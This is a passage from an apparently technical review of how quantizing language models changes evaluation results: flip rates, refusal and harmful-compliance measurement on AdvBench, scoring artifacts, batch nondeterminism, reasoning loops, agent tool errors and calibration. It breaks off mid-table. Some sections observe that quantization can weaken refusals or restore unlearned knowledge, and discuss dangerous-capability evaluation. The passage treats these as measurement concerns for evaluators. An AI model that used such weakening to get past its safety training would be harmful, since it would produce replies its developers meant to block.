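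The build can also introduce chance variation. With GPTQ and AWQ, a different sample of calibration text produces a different build. Singh made builds with both methods using five samples and compared them on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Testing one build per method is enough to evaluate those two builds, but not to establish which method is better.

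### Many tests and sampled replies

An audit of five models with four builds each involves 20 comparisons. If no build differs from its original and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. If the p-value of 0.013 in the worked example were the smallest of four, it would become 0.054 and no longer be significant.

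Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmark results in three ways instead of testing each benchmark separately. One test pools all the questions, one uses the benchmark with the clearest loss, and one combines the p-values. They report a loss if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05. In the worst case this could raise the false alarm rate to 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations. The evidence is weak for one loss they highlight, 0.29 points for Llama-3.3-70B with an 8-bit cache. It was significant in two of the three tests (p = 0.025 and 0.046) but not in the third (p = 0.076).

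Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Suppose the original complies with a certain prompt 20% of the time and the compressed model 30%. If each model replies once, one will comply and the other refuse 38% of the time. But two replies from the original will differ in this way 32% of the time, so most of the 38% flip rate comes from sampling.

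The evaluator can reduce this noise by collecting several replies per prompt and comparing the two models' average rates on each prompt. Ten replies to each of 100 prompts provide less information than one reply to each of 1,000 prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. The evaluator should therefore calculate the interval using the prompt, not the reply, as the unit.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the randomness of sampling but can hide a failure. A model that complies with a request 30% of the time when sampled may refuse every time under greedy decoding.

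### Rare failures

If a build produces no harmful replies in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A build with failure rate *p* passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*, a bound known as the rule of three.

Zero failures in 1,000 trials rule out failure rates above 0.3%. A model with that rate would still produce about 3,000 harmful replies to a million similar requests. If the original and the compressed model both pass 1,000 trials, the original could still fail once in 10,000 requests and the compressed model 30 times as often. Showing that the compressed model's rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

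The rule of three also applies to flips. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) restarted a llama.cpp server and found that none of 2,400 decisions changed. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.125% on the flip rate. They report 0.15% because they use the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Repeating one prompt under greedy decoding adds no information, and testing a thousand blunt requests reveals little about how the model responds to skilled attempts to bypass its refusals.

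### Scoring errors that change with precision

Using more prompts reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct a scoring method that works less well on one of the two models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) analyse this problem in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They use the term "instrument" for anything that turns replies into scores, such as a keyword list, a judge model or a rule for marking multiple-choice answers.

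Suppose that the instrument detects refusals. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of true refusals that it detects, and its specificity *c* is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unmarked. If the true refusal rate is π, the measured rate is

*m* = *s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π).

The first part counts refusals that the instrument detects, and the second counts other replies that it mistakes for refusals. With the subscript *f* for the original (in float16, another name for FP16) and *q* for the quantized build, the measured change is

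*m*_q − *m*_f = (*s*_f + *c*_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (*s*_q − *s*_f)π_q − (*c*_q − *c*_f)(1 − π_q).

The first term is the true change multiplied by a number that is at most one. This number is positive for any instrument better than chance, so the term can shrink the change but can't reverse it. The second and third terms are the effects of changes in the instrument's sensitivity and specificity. Both are zero if sensitivity and specificity are the same at both precisions. Otherwise, they can create an apparent change where there was none or reverse the direction of a real one.

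The following invented cases show the effect of each term. The specificity is 95% throughout.

| True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Measured refusal rate | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 56.0% → 47.5% | −10 | −8.5 |
| 60% → 60% | 90% → 80% | 56.0% → 50.0% | 0 | −6.0 |
| 60% → 64% | 90% → 80% | 56.0% → 53.0% | +4 | −3.0 |

Sensitivity could fall in this way if the build refused in words missing from the keyword list. The test would then show a loss of safety even though the build refused at least as often as the original.

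Abbas and colleagues looked for such errors in eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They ran each model at float16, in NF4, and with LLM.int8(), a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. They tested safety with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. A simple detector counted a reply as a refusal if any of 30 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 200 characters.

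Two people then labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench instructions. The detector found only 33% of the refusals they labelled, but this does not reflect its usual performance, because the researchers had deliberately included 20 replies of two kinds that they knew it missed. One model family wrote "can't" with a curved apostrophe that did not match the list, and some replies refused only after a long preamble. Outside these two groups, the detector found 60% of refusals. Across all the replies, it marked 91% as many refusals as a corrected version that accepted both apostrophes and read the whole reply.

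Using the corrected detector, the measured refusal rate fell by 4.7 points from float16 to NF4, averaged over the eight models. To estimate the true change, Abbas and colleagues sorted all the AdvBench replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated the reply safe. They used the human labels to find the share of true refusals and of harmful replies in each group, then weighted these shares by the size of each group at each precision.

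By this estimate, refusal fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 (95% interval 1.7 to 3.5). The detector measured a 4.7-point drop in refusal, of which about 2.6 points became harmful replies, 1.0 became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful reply would have overstated the rise in harm by about 80%. When WildGuard, a stronger classifier, replaced Llama Guard, the estimated rise in harmful compliance was 3.0 points.

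The estimate assumes that, within each group, the share of harmful replies is the same at both precisions. If the share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, the rise would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The difference estimated from the labelled replies is 4.9 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +31.0, which is too wide to test the assumption. The interval around the 2.6-point rise is therefore narrow because of the assumption, not because there is a lot of data. The two annotators also agreed only moderately often before they resolved their disagreements. Using WildGuard alone also gave a rise, of 3.9 points, so the evidence that harmful compliance rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose.

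Multiple-choice scoring can matter even more. HaluEval asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a false but plausible one. On its 2,000 questions, the measured effect of NF4 on SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study, depended on the scoring rule:

| How the evaluator scores the model's choice | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token of each answer | +9.8 |
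| Total log-probability of each answer | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Probability of the letter A or B, original order | −13.6 |
| Probability of the letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

In the first two methods, known as cloze scoring, the evaluator gives the model one answer at a time and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The total favours short answers because every extra token lowers it, and the average largely removes this advantage. In the other two methods, the prompt includes both answers and the model picks a letter. Small models often pick by position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer was always first and 0.5% when it was always second.

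NF4 made five of the eight models more likely to choose the first option and the other three less likely, with changes of up to 11 points. When the correct answer always comes first, such a change looks like a gain or loss of knowledge. Option position does not fully explain the disagreement between cloze and letter scoring. Abbas and colleagues compared 64 measured changes in accuracy under the two methods and found a correlation of only 0.10. If sampling noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have been about 0.77. When they placed every option in every position and averaged the results, the correlation with cloze scoring was still only 0.13.

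The study recommends cloze scoring for small models, with results reported for more than one way of adjusting for answer length. Larger models usually handle lettered options better, and the study can't show whether they would have the same problem.

### Why the same model can give different outputs

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In BF16, neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 256 + 2, which is 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that using a wider format for some steps reduces such differences but does not guarantee identical results. Kübler and colleagues report that the paper found the accuracy of reasoning models can vary by up to 9% between runs that should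 be equivalent.

A GPU divides a long sum among many parallel units and then combines the partial results. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that how a GPU divides the work depends on the size of the input. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, so one user's requests can change the order of addition in another's. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, says that hosted models give varying answers mainly because the batch size changes with the number of requests.

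Like errors from quantization, these tiny differences can swap the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the reply can then diverge even under greedy decoding, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. *DiFR* (2025) describes reducing this variation with kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic on the GPU) that add in the same order whatever the batch size. This removes much of the variation when the hardware and software stay the same. The output of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their parts, can also depend on the batch because requests share a limited number of places in each part.

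Blagojevich and Sunderland compared this noise with the effect of quantization. They tested two Cloudflare models that choose from fixed options, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. Each comparison used the same 2,400 decisions.

| What changed | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
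| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, BF16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size 8 instead of 1, BF16 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for one type of layer, BF16 | 10 | 14 |
| BF16 to Q8_0, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| BF16 to FP8, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| BF16 to Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| BF16 to NVFP4, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Quantization to 4 bits flipped far more decisions than any other change. Q8_0 flipped about as many as restarting an NVFP4 server did, although restarting llama.cpp flipped none. Each build therefore needs its own repeat run, and one repeat may not be enough. On its third start, the larger model's NVFP4 build differed from its second run on 4 decisions and from its first on 22. The three runs differed from the original model on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, so restarts affected which decisions flipped more than how many.

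A model's answers depend much more on how questions are batched with LLM.int8() than at float16. Abbas and colleagues gave six models the first 500 HaluEval questions in four arrangements, including one question at a time. Changing the arrangement changed 0.8 to 6.4% of choices with LLM.int8() and at most 0.6% at float16. Depending on the model, changing the arrangement changed 57 to 119% as many choices as switching from float16 to 8-bit did. Repeating the same arrangement changed no choices, so the method is deterministic for a given arrangement.

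One possible cause was how LLM.int8() handles unusually large activations. It detects them across the whole batch and keeps them at 16 bits, so one request can affect the rounding of another. When the researchers switched this step off, the dependence remained in five of the six models. The sixth no longer worked properly, so its result is weak evidence. When they instead kept nearly all activations at 16 bits, the extra dependence disappeared.

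Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause the problem. Suppose the scale is 0.1 and an activation is 0.2499 in one batch and 0.2501 in another. The first rounds to 0.2 and the second to 0.3, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes 0.1. NF4 avoids this because it rounds only the weights and computes in float16. Rearranging the batches changed at most 0.4% of its choices.

Blagojevich and Sunderland could not identify why NVFP4's decisions changed the most between restarts. NVFP4 as used on the Cloudflare models also rounds activations, which may be part of the reason, but FP8 rounds them too, and the larger model's FP8 build flipped no decisions when restarted.

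Batch dependence can change many individual safety labels while leaving the refusal rate almost unchanged. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B the AdvBench instructions in two orders, in batches of eight. At float16, 92% of the replies were identical across the two orders and one refusal label changed. With LLM.int8(), only 4% were identical and 35 labels changed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. The 8-bit model was not a null build, because it refused more often than the float16 model in both orders, by 9.2 and 10.0 percentage points.

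## Experiments on accuracy and calibration

Published claims that compression is harmless usually rest on average benchmark scores. Careful 8-bit and 4-bit quantization leaves those averages almost unchanged for large models. Scores drop more when the model is small, the task is hard or the precision is very low, and some benchmarks fail to detect errors that compression adds.

### Benchmark averages from 8 bits down to 3

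Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They compared the 16-bit originals with FP8 and INT8 versions, which round weights and activations to 8 bits, and with INT4 versions, which use GPTQ to round only the weights to 4 bits. They used two sets of benchmarks. The older set covers school maths, general knowledge and common sense. The harder set includes expert-level science and competition maths, and its scores are adjusted to remove what a model would get by guessing.

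| Model and benchmark set | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, older | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| 70B, older | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| 405B, older | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 8B, harder | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 70B, harder | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 405B, harder | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

No average fell by more than 1.2 points, and four rose slightly. Kurtić and colleagues chose their quantization settings on the older set, so the harder set is the more independent test.

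The small losses depend on those settings. In an earlier study, the INT8 build of the 405B model scored 10 points below its FP8 build on the harder set, and better tuning cut the gap to 0.7 points. At 4 bits, calibrating on random tokens instead of real text lowered accuracy. The quantization method also mattered more on some tasks than on others. GPTQ and AWQ builds of the 8B model had nearly equal averages on the two benchmark sets, but on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the GPTQ build scored 67.1% and the AWQ build 63.0%, against 67.3% for the original. Other builds with the same nominal precision may do worse than these well-made ones.

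Simple rounding of a very small model causes a much steeper decline. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulated round-to-nearest quantization on Qwen3-0.6B, with one scale for every 128 weights. The test used 8,398 multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Bits per element | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 49.6% | 5.0% |
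| 8 | 49.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% |

The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B lost 12.8 points of accuracy, more than ten times the loss of the 4-bit Llama builds, and the 3-bit copy did no better than guessing. Shorter blocks, with one scale for every 32 weights, reduced the 4-bit loss to 10.0 points, and the larger Qwen3-1.7B lost 6.9 points with the same block size. The 6-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B matched the original's accuracy, even though nearly one in six answers had changed.

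### Changed answers behind a stable average

Dutta and colleagues introduced flip counting for large language models. Felicio notes that Xu and colleagues (2021) had already measured "label loyalty", a kind of flip rate, in compressed copies of BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model.

On a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues argue that gains and losses still cancel because the models had smaller margins on questions they got wrong, so those answers changed more often. On MMLU, a 4-bit build of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

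If the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then at these rates the build loses 30 of those correct answers and changes 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If each changed wrong answer were equally likely to move to any of the three other options, about 18 of the 53 would become correct, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. In practice, more of them usually become correct, so the two models' scores are closer than this.

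Flips are more common on harder tasks. Dutta and colleagues found that 4-bit builds from the bitsandbytes library had flip rates of 8 to 16% on MMLU and 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical knowledge. Flip rates for 8-bit and 4-bit builds were 12 to 30% on GSM8K, where a model must work through several steps, but only 2 to 4% on TriviaQA, which asks for single facts.

Khan and T also describe a later test of the same idea at precisions from 8 to 2 bits. It measured correctness agreement, the overlap between the questions the original model answers correctly and those the quantized build answers correctly. The build's behaviour diverged from the original's at moderate precision even when accuracy appeared to hold.

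None of these distances shows which model is better. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) extends the work of Dutta and colleagues to builds that score close to the original and have a low KL divergence from it. Among those builds, KL divergence no longer correlates with quality. Someone choosing between two good builds therefore needs their scores on the intended task as well as their distance from the original.

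### Mathematics and long reasoning

Testing on multi-step mathematics shows losses that are hidden by general averages, especially in small models. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The 4-bit models in the table use GPTQ, and the 8-bit models use SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights.

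| Model | GSM8K, 16 → 4 bits | MATH, 16 → 4 bits | MATH at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0 → 85.1 | 72.5 → 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 → 78.9 | 50.7 → 46.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.2 → 59.9 | 43.7 → 31.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.6 → 39.6 | 20.6 → 15.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.4 → 26.6 | 24.0 → 7.2 | 24.0 |

Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, while rounding to 4 bits lowered the smallest model's score by 16.8 points on each test. Li and colleagues report a loss of up to 69.81%, but this is the same model's relative loss on MATH, where its score fell from 23.98% to 7.24%. Relative losses are even less informative on AIME, a set of very hard competition problems. AIME scores move in steps of 1.11 points, as they would on a set of 90 problems, so the reported 100% loss for Llama-3.2-3B means it went from solving four problems to none.

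Li and colleagues had five language models label 9,908 failed solutions to find where they went wrong, and human annotators settled disagreements. Quantization mainly added mistakes in choosing or applying a method and in calculation, with fewer added misunderstandings of the underlying concepts. The first mistake tended to come early, and later steps built on it.

Among models trained to reason at length before answering, the smaller ones also lose more accuracy when quantized. Kurtić and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on three reasoning benchmarks and sampled 20 replies to each question. INT4 lowered the 1.5B model's average score from 50.0 to 46.8, but the 32B model's score fell only from 76.3 to 75.9.

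At 2 bits, a reasoning model may also fail to finish a problem. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3 models up to 32,000 tokens per problem. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the 2-bit Qwen3-8B scored 17.2% and the 2-bit Qwen3-32B scored 65.0%. The models' written reasoning often repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

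Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish two failures. In a path-finding failure, the model starts looping before it produces an answer. In a commitment failure, it produces an answer, often the correct one, but keeps checking and restating it. Across combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy tended to fall more where looping rose more, with a correlation of −0.85.

The token limit affects comparisons between 16-bit and quantized models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the accuracy of the 16-bit version of Qwen3-32B. The 2-bit version's accuracy hardly changed, although its reasoning traces became much longer. A test with a low limit would have shown a smaller accuracy gap and left out most of the 2-bit version's extra computation.

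Accuracy can recover if software detects the loops. When a trace began to repeat, Alimaskina and colleagues either accepted an answer from earlier in the trace or passed the problem to the 16-bit model. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. But this system includes the original model, so someone running only the 2-bit file would not get the higher score.

### Long inputs and other languages

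Kurtić and colleagues tested quantized models on long inputs with RULER, a benchmark in which a model must find and combine information in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. INT4 quantization lowered the 8B model's average score from 82.8 to 81.1 and the 70B model's from 83.3 to 82.2. The 8-bit versions lost at most 0.8 points.

An average over many lengths can obscure a large loss on the longest texts. If a test gives equal weight to six lengths, a 10-point loss at the longest one alone lowers the average by 1.7 points, the same amount the 8B model lost. These experiments also left the key-value cache at 16 bits, although operators who serve long texts have the most reason to compress it, because it grows with every token.

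English benchmarks are weak evidence about other languages, which Kurtić and colleagues did not test. Marchisio and colleagues (2024), cited by Abbas and colleagues, found that automatic metrics underestimate damage that human evaluators notice. In Japanese, scores fell by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16.0% when people judged replies to realistic prompts. The Bangla study described earlier also found a large loss in one model, though the build itself may have been the cause. An evaluator who needs results for a language should therefore test the build in that language and have people judge some of the replies.

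### Agents that recover from their mistakes

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a function that looks up a customer's order. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six Gemma and Qwen models as customer-service agents on the τ²-bench benchmark. For each of ten combinations of model and setting (retail or telecom), they ran 456 conversations at each precision. Another language model, always at 16 bits, played the customer.

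Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced no significant change in the share of tasks solved in any of the ten combinations. In seven of them, equivalence tests ruled out changes of more than 7.5 points. But the tool calls of Gemma-4-31B in the telecom setting had changed considerably:

| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of tool calls naming a tool the agent does not have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
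| Number of such calls | 649 | 1,646 |
| Conversations that ended because of too many failed calls | 5 | 46 |

The benchmark allows an agent ten failed calls before ending the conversation, so the agent can usually retry and still solve the task. When Jang and colleagues reanalyzed the logs and counted a conversation as successful only if it had at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. This matters for deployments that tolerate fewer mistakes than the benchmark does, for example because a wrong call does harm or the user will not wait for another attempt.

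The original model's logs could be used to predict what kind of mistake the 4-bit agent would make, but not how often. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit agent's calls to missing tools were to tools that the original had never wrongly called. A second Gemma model had almost the same error rate at 16 bits, 19.3%, but its rate rose only to 23.1% at 4 bits, which was not a significant change. Qwen-3.6-27B's rate started at 0.4% and stayed near that level. Rounding to 8 bits did not significantly raise this error rate in any telecom model.

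### Degradation at 4 bits and collapse at 2 bits

Losses at 8 and 4 bits are a poor guide to performance at 2 bits, where the model may fail in a different way. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how GPTQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B recall facts. Each prompt named a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital city", and the model had to supply the missing word.

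Accuracy fell moderately at 4 bits, and when the model got a fact wrong, the correct answer was usually still among its five most probable words. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero. The correct answer typically ranked in the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the" instead.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the later layers still worked. They ran the original model on a prompt, copied its internal state at one layer and one token, and inserted that state into the quantized build as it processed the same prompt. The 4-bit build often recovered the fact when they replaced the state at the subject's last token in an early layer, so its later layers could evidently still use a correct signal. The same replacement had no effect on the 2-bit build.

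The researchers call the 4-bit failure signal degradation, meaning that the model follows the original's computation but with less precise values. They call the 2-bit failure computation collapse, meaning that essential parts of the network stop working. In the feed-forward layers, for instance, gates control which neurons become active. More than 30% of the gate inputs in the 2-bit build had the opposite sign from the original's, so the build activated largely different neurons. Repairs without retraining helped the 4-bit build but not the 2-bit one.

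The margin model fits signal degradation, where a small error is added to a working computation, but it can't predict what a collapsed model will do. The number of bits does not determine which failure occurs. Alimaskina and colleagues tested a 2-bit build of Qwen3-32B that solved 65% of MATH-500, which would be impossible if its computation had collapsed completely. It was a larger model from another family, and some of its traces failed only because it did not stop generating.

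### Inputs and models that lose more

Quantization increases a model's errors much more on some texts than on others, and different methods tend to affect the same texts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of methods, the two methods' errors on a collection of web text had an average correlation of 0.82.

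The original model can be used to partly predict which texts will have large errors after quantization. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the size of that total in the original model was correlated with the later quantization error. The model's predictions on texts with large errors depended on precise values in the last layers. Inputs that one quantized version handles badly are therefore a good first test for other quantized versions of the same model. However, the correlation concerns errors in predicting web text and may not hold for refusals or benchmark answers.

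The amount of training data may also matter. Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that post-training quantization does more damage the more data a model has trained on, and that extra training data eventually makes the quantized model worse. Their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, lost only about one point at 4 bits in the tests by Kurtić and colleagues. A heavily trained model can therefore still work well at 4 bits, but one result isn't enough to test the trend. That would require quantizing the same model at several stages of its training. Without such a test, developers who train a new version for longer have reason to repeat the quantization tests rather than rely on the previous version's results.

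### Whether the original's score is an upper bound

If a compressed model could never outperform its original, an evaluator could test only the original for a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, and a low score would hold for every build. There is good reason to think it couldn't, since compression starts from the original's weights and adds at most a small sample of calibration text, which leaves a build almost no source of new knowledge. Training has also tuned the weights to work together, so an arbitrary change is more likely to harm the model than improve it. Benchmark averages are consistent with this, since most changes are losses and the gains are small.

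Individual scores sometimes rise after quantization. In 63 comparisons on the older benchmark set, the largest gain Kurtić and colleagues found was on GSM8K, where the INT8 version of the 8B model scored 84.8% and the original scored 82.8%. With that many comparisons, chance could explain the gain.

Some results on small models are less likely to be due to chance. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 significantly raised accuracy on HaluEval in three of eight models. The largest gain, for SmolLM2-1.7B, became a loss under another scoring rule. The gain of 6.1 points for SmolLM2-360M was more robust. It remained significant when the model chose between lettered options in either order, and although it was not significant under two other rules, no rule reversed it. Models of this size often score close to random guessing, so quantization may have given the model a useful preference for one kind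 of answer rather than more knowledge.

The bound is even weaker for individual questions. In the MMLU example, the build got 30 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, but it also correctly answered at least 18 that the original had got wrong. These changes hardly affect the average, but they matter if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can give one particular dangerous answer.

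The original model can also score low because it refuses to answer or because its developer has suppressed some of its knowledge. If quantization weakens refusal, or restores knowledge that the developer tried to remove by "unlearning", the quantized model can score higher without being more capable. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should therefore test the original with its refusals removed as far as possible.

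Compression also makes each attempt cheaper. Kurtić and colleagues estimate that INT4 reduces the cost of a query by a factor of 2 to 3 for the 8B and 70B models, and by 5 to 7 for the 405B model, when a server handles one query at a time. Suppose that the original solves a task in 10% of attempts, and that a build solves it in 8% at a third of the cost. Three attempts with the build then cost the same as one with the original, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92³, or 22%. The build is therefore more useful for the same money, despite being less capable per attempt, provided that the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct result.

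Once a build is fine-tuned, the original model's score is no longer an upper limit on the build's score, because the new data can teach the build things the original did not know. Li and colleagues brought their 4-bit models close to full-precision accuracy in mathematics with as few as 332 training examples and three to five minutes of training on one GPU. For an 8-bit or carefully quantized 4-bit build that has not been modified further, the original's average score is a reasonable estimate of the upper limit if refusals don't affect the scores and both models get the same number of attempts. That estimate has sampling error, so an original that scores just below a danger threshold does not establish that its builds are also below it.

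### What expected calibration error measures

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. This sense of calibration is unrelated to the calibration text that GPTQ uses. Evaluators usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

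An invented example with 100 answers and two bins shows the calculation:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 40 | 60% | 22 (55%) | 5 points |
| Higher confidence | 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.11. Real evaluations use more bins, often 10 or 15, and the result depends somewhat on where the evaluator sets their boundaries.

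Early work suggested that quantization makes calibration worse. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) compared models from four families with their 4-bit GPTQ versions on six tests of common sense and reading. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, average confidence in the correct answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 61.1% to 59.7% for Mistral-7B. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure.

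The largest effect on calibration highlighted in the paper was also for LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, where calibration error rose by about 4 points from 37.8. The original model was therefore already badly calibrated, and quantization increased the error by about a tenth. But for OPT-125M on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the error fell by 3.5 points.

Later studies also found modest effects that vary by model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that confidence was slightly lower at 4 bits in most cases, and that higher confidence did not consistently go with higher accuracy. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reviews two further studies from 2025. One found that calibration shifted more severely in some model families than in others. The other, by Liu and colleagues, applied a post-hoc correction to the confidence of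 quantized models.

### Calibration changes that come from response bias

Abbas and colleagues measured 80 changes in ECE across eight small models, five benchmarks and two precisions. Only 11 had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and about 4 would do so by chance. Calibration improved in six of the 11 and worsened in five. In equivalence tests, 48 of the 80 changes fell within 0.02 of zero and 68 within 0.03. For these models, quantization had no consistent effect on calibration, and most changes were smaller than those that first caused concern.

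The two largest losses came from a change in response bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the question. An invented example shows how this raises the ECE without any loss of knowledge. Suppose "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions in a test, and a model with no relevant knowledge always answers "yes" with 60% confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. If rounding makes it always answer "no", still with 60% confidence, only 40% of its answers are correct and its ECE rises to 0.20.

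Something similar happened to SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ. At 4 bits its ECE rose by 0.154, by far the largest increase in the study. The model could barely tell true statements from false ones before or after quantization, but its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, although 62% of the correct answers were "yes". Abbas and colleagues corrected for this by adding a constant, estimated on the other half of the questions, to the model's preference for "yes". After the correction, the 4-bit model's ECE was 0.031 lower than the original model's.

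Llama-3.2-1B had the second largest loss, 0.037. Unlike SmolLM2-135M, it had some ability to answer the questions, but its share of "yes" answers also fell, from 48% to 38%. The same correction turned its loss into an improvement of 0.008. An evaluator who sees a build's ECE rise on a yes-or-no test should therefore check how often it gives each answer before concluding that its confidence has become less reliable.

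A simple correction can also improve calibration more than the choice of precision does. The 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B that Khan and T tested was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.181. Using half the questions, they fitted a formula that estimates the model's accuracy from the spread of its probabilities. On the other half, the ECE fell to 0.032. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same formula left an ECE of 0.073, and a version with three measures of confidence reduced it to 0.021. A correction that works for one model may therefore not be enough for another.

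### Disagreement between precisions as a warning of error

Since rounding mostly changes uncertain answers, a user might run a question through two copies of a model at different precisions and distrust the answer if the two copies answer differently. Khan and T tested this by taking the answer from an 8-bit copy and checking it against a lower-precision copy. The best warning score used the probability that a 6-bit copy assigned to the 8-bit copy's answer.

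They compared it with entropy, which measures how evenly the 8-bit copy spreads its probability over the options and needs no second run. They rated each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. The last column gives the smaller model's accuracy on the half of the questions with the lowest warning scores. Its accuracy on all the questions is 49.6%.

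| Warning score | AUROC, Qwen3-0.6B | AUROC, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy on the safest half, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
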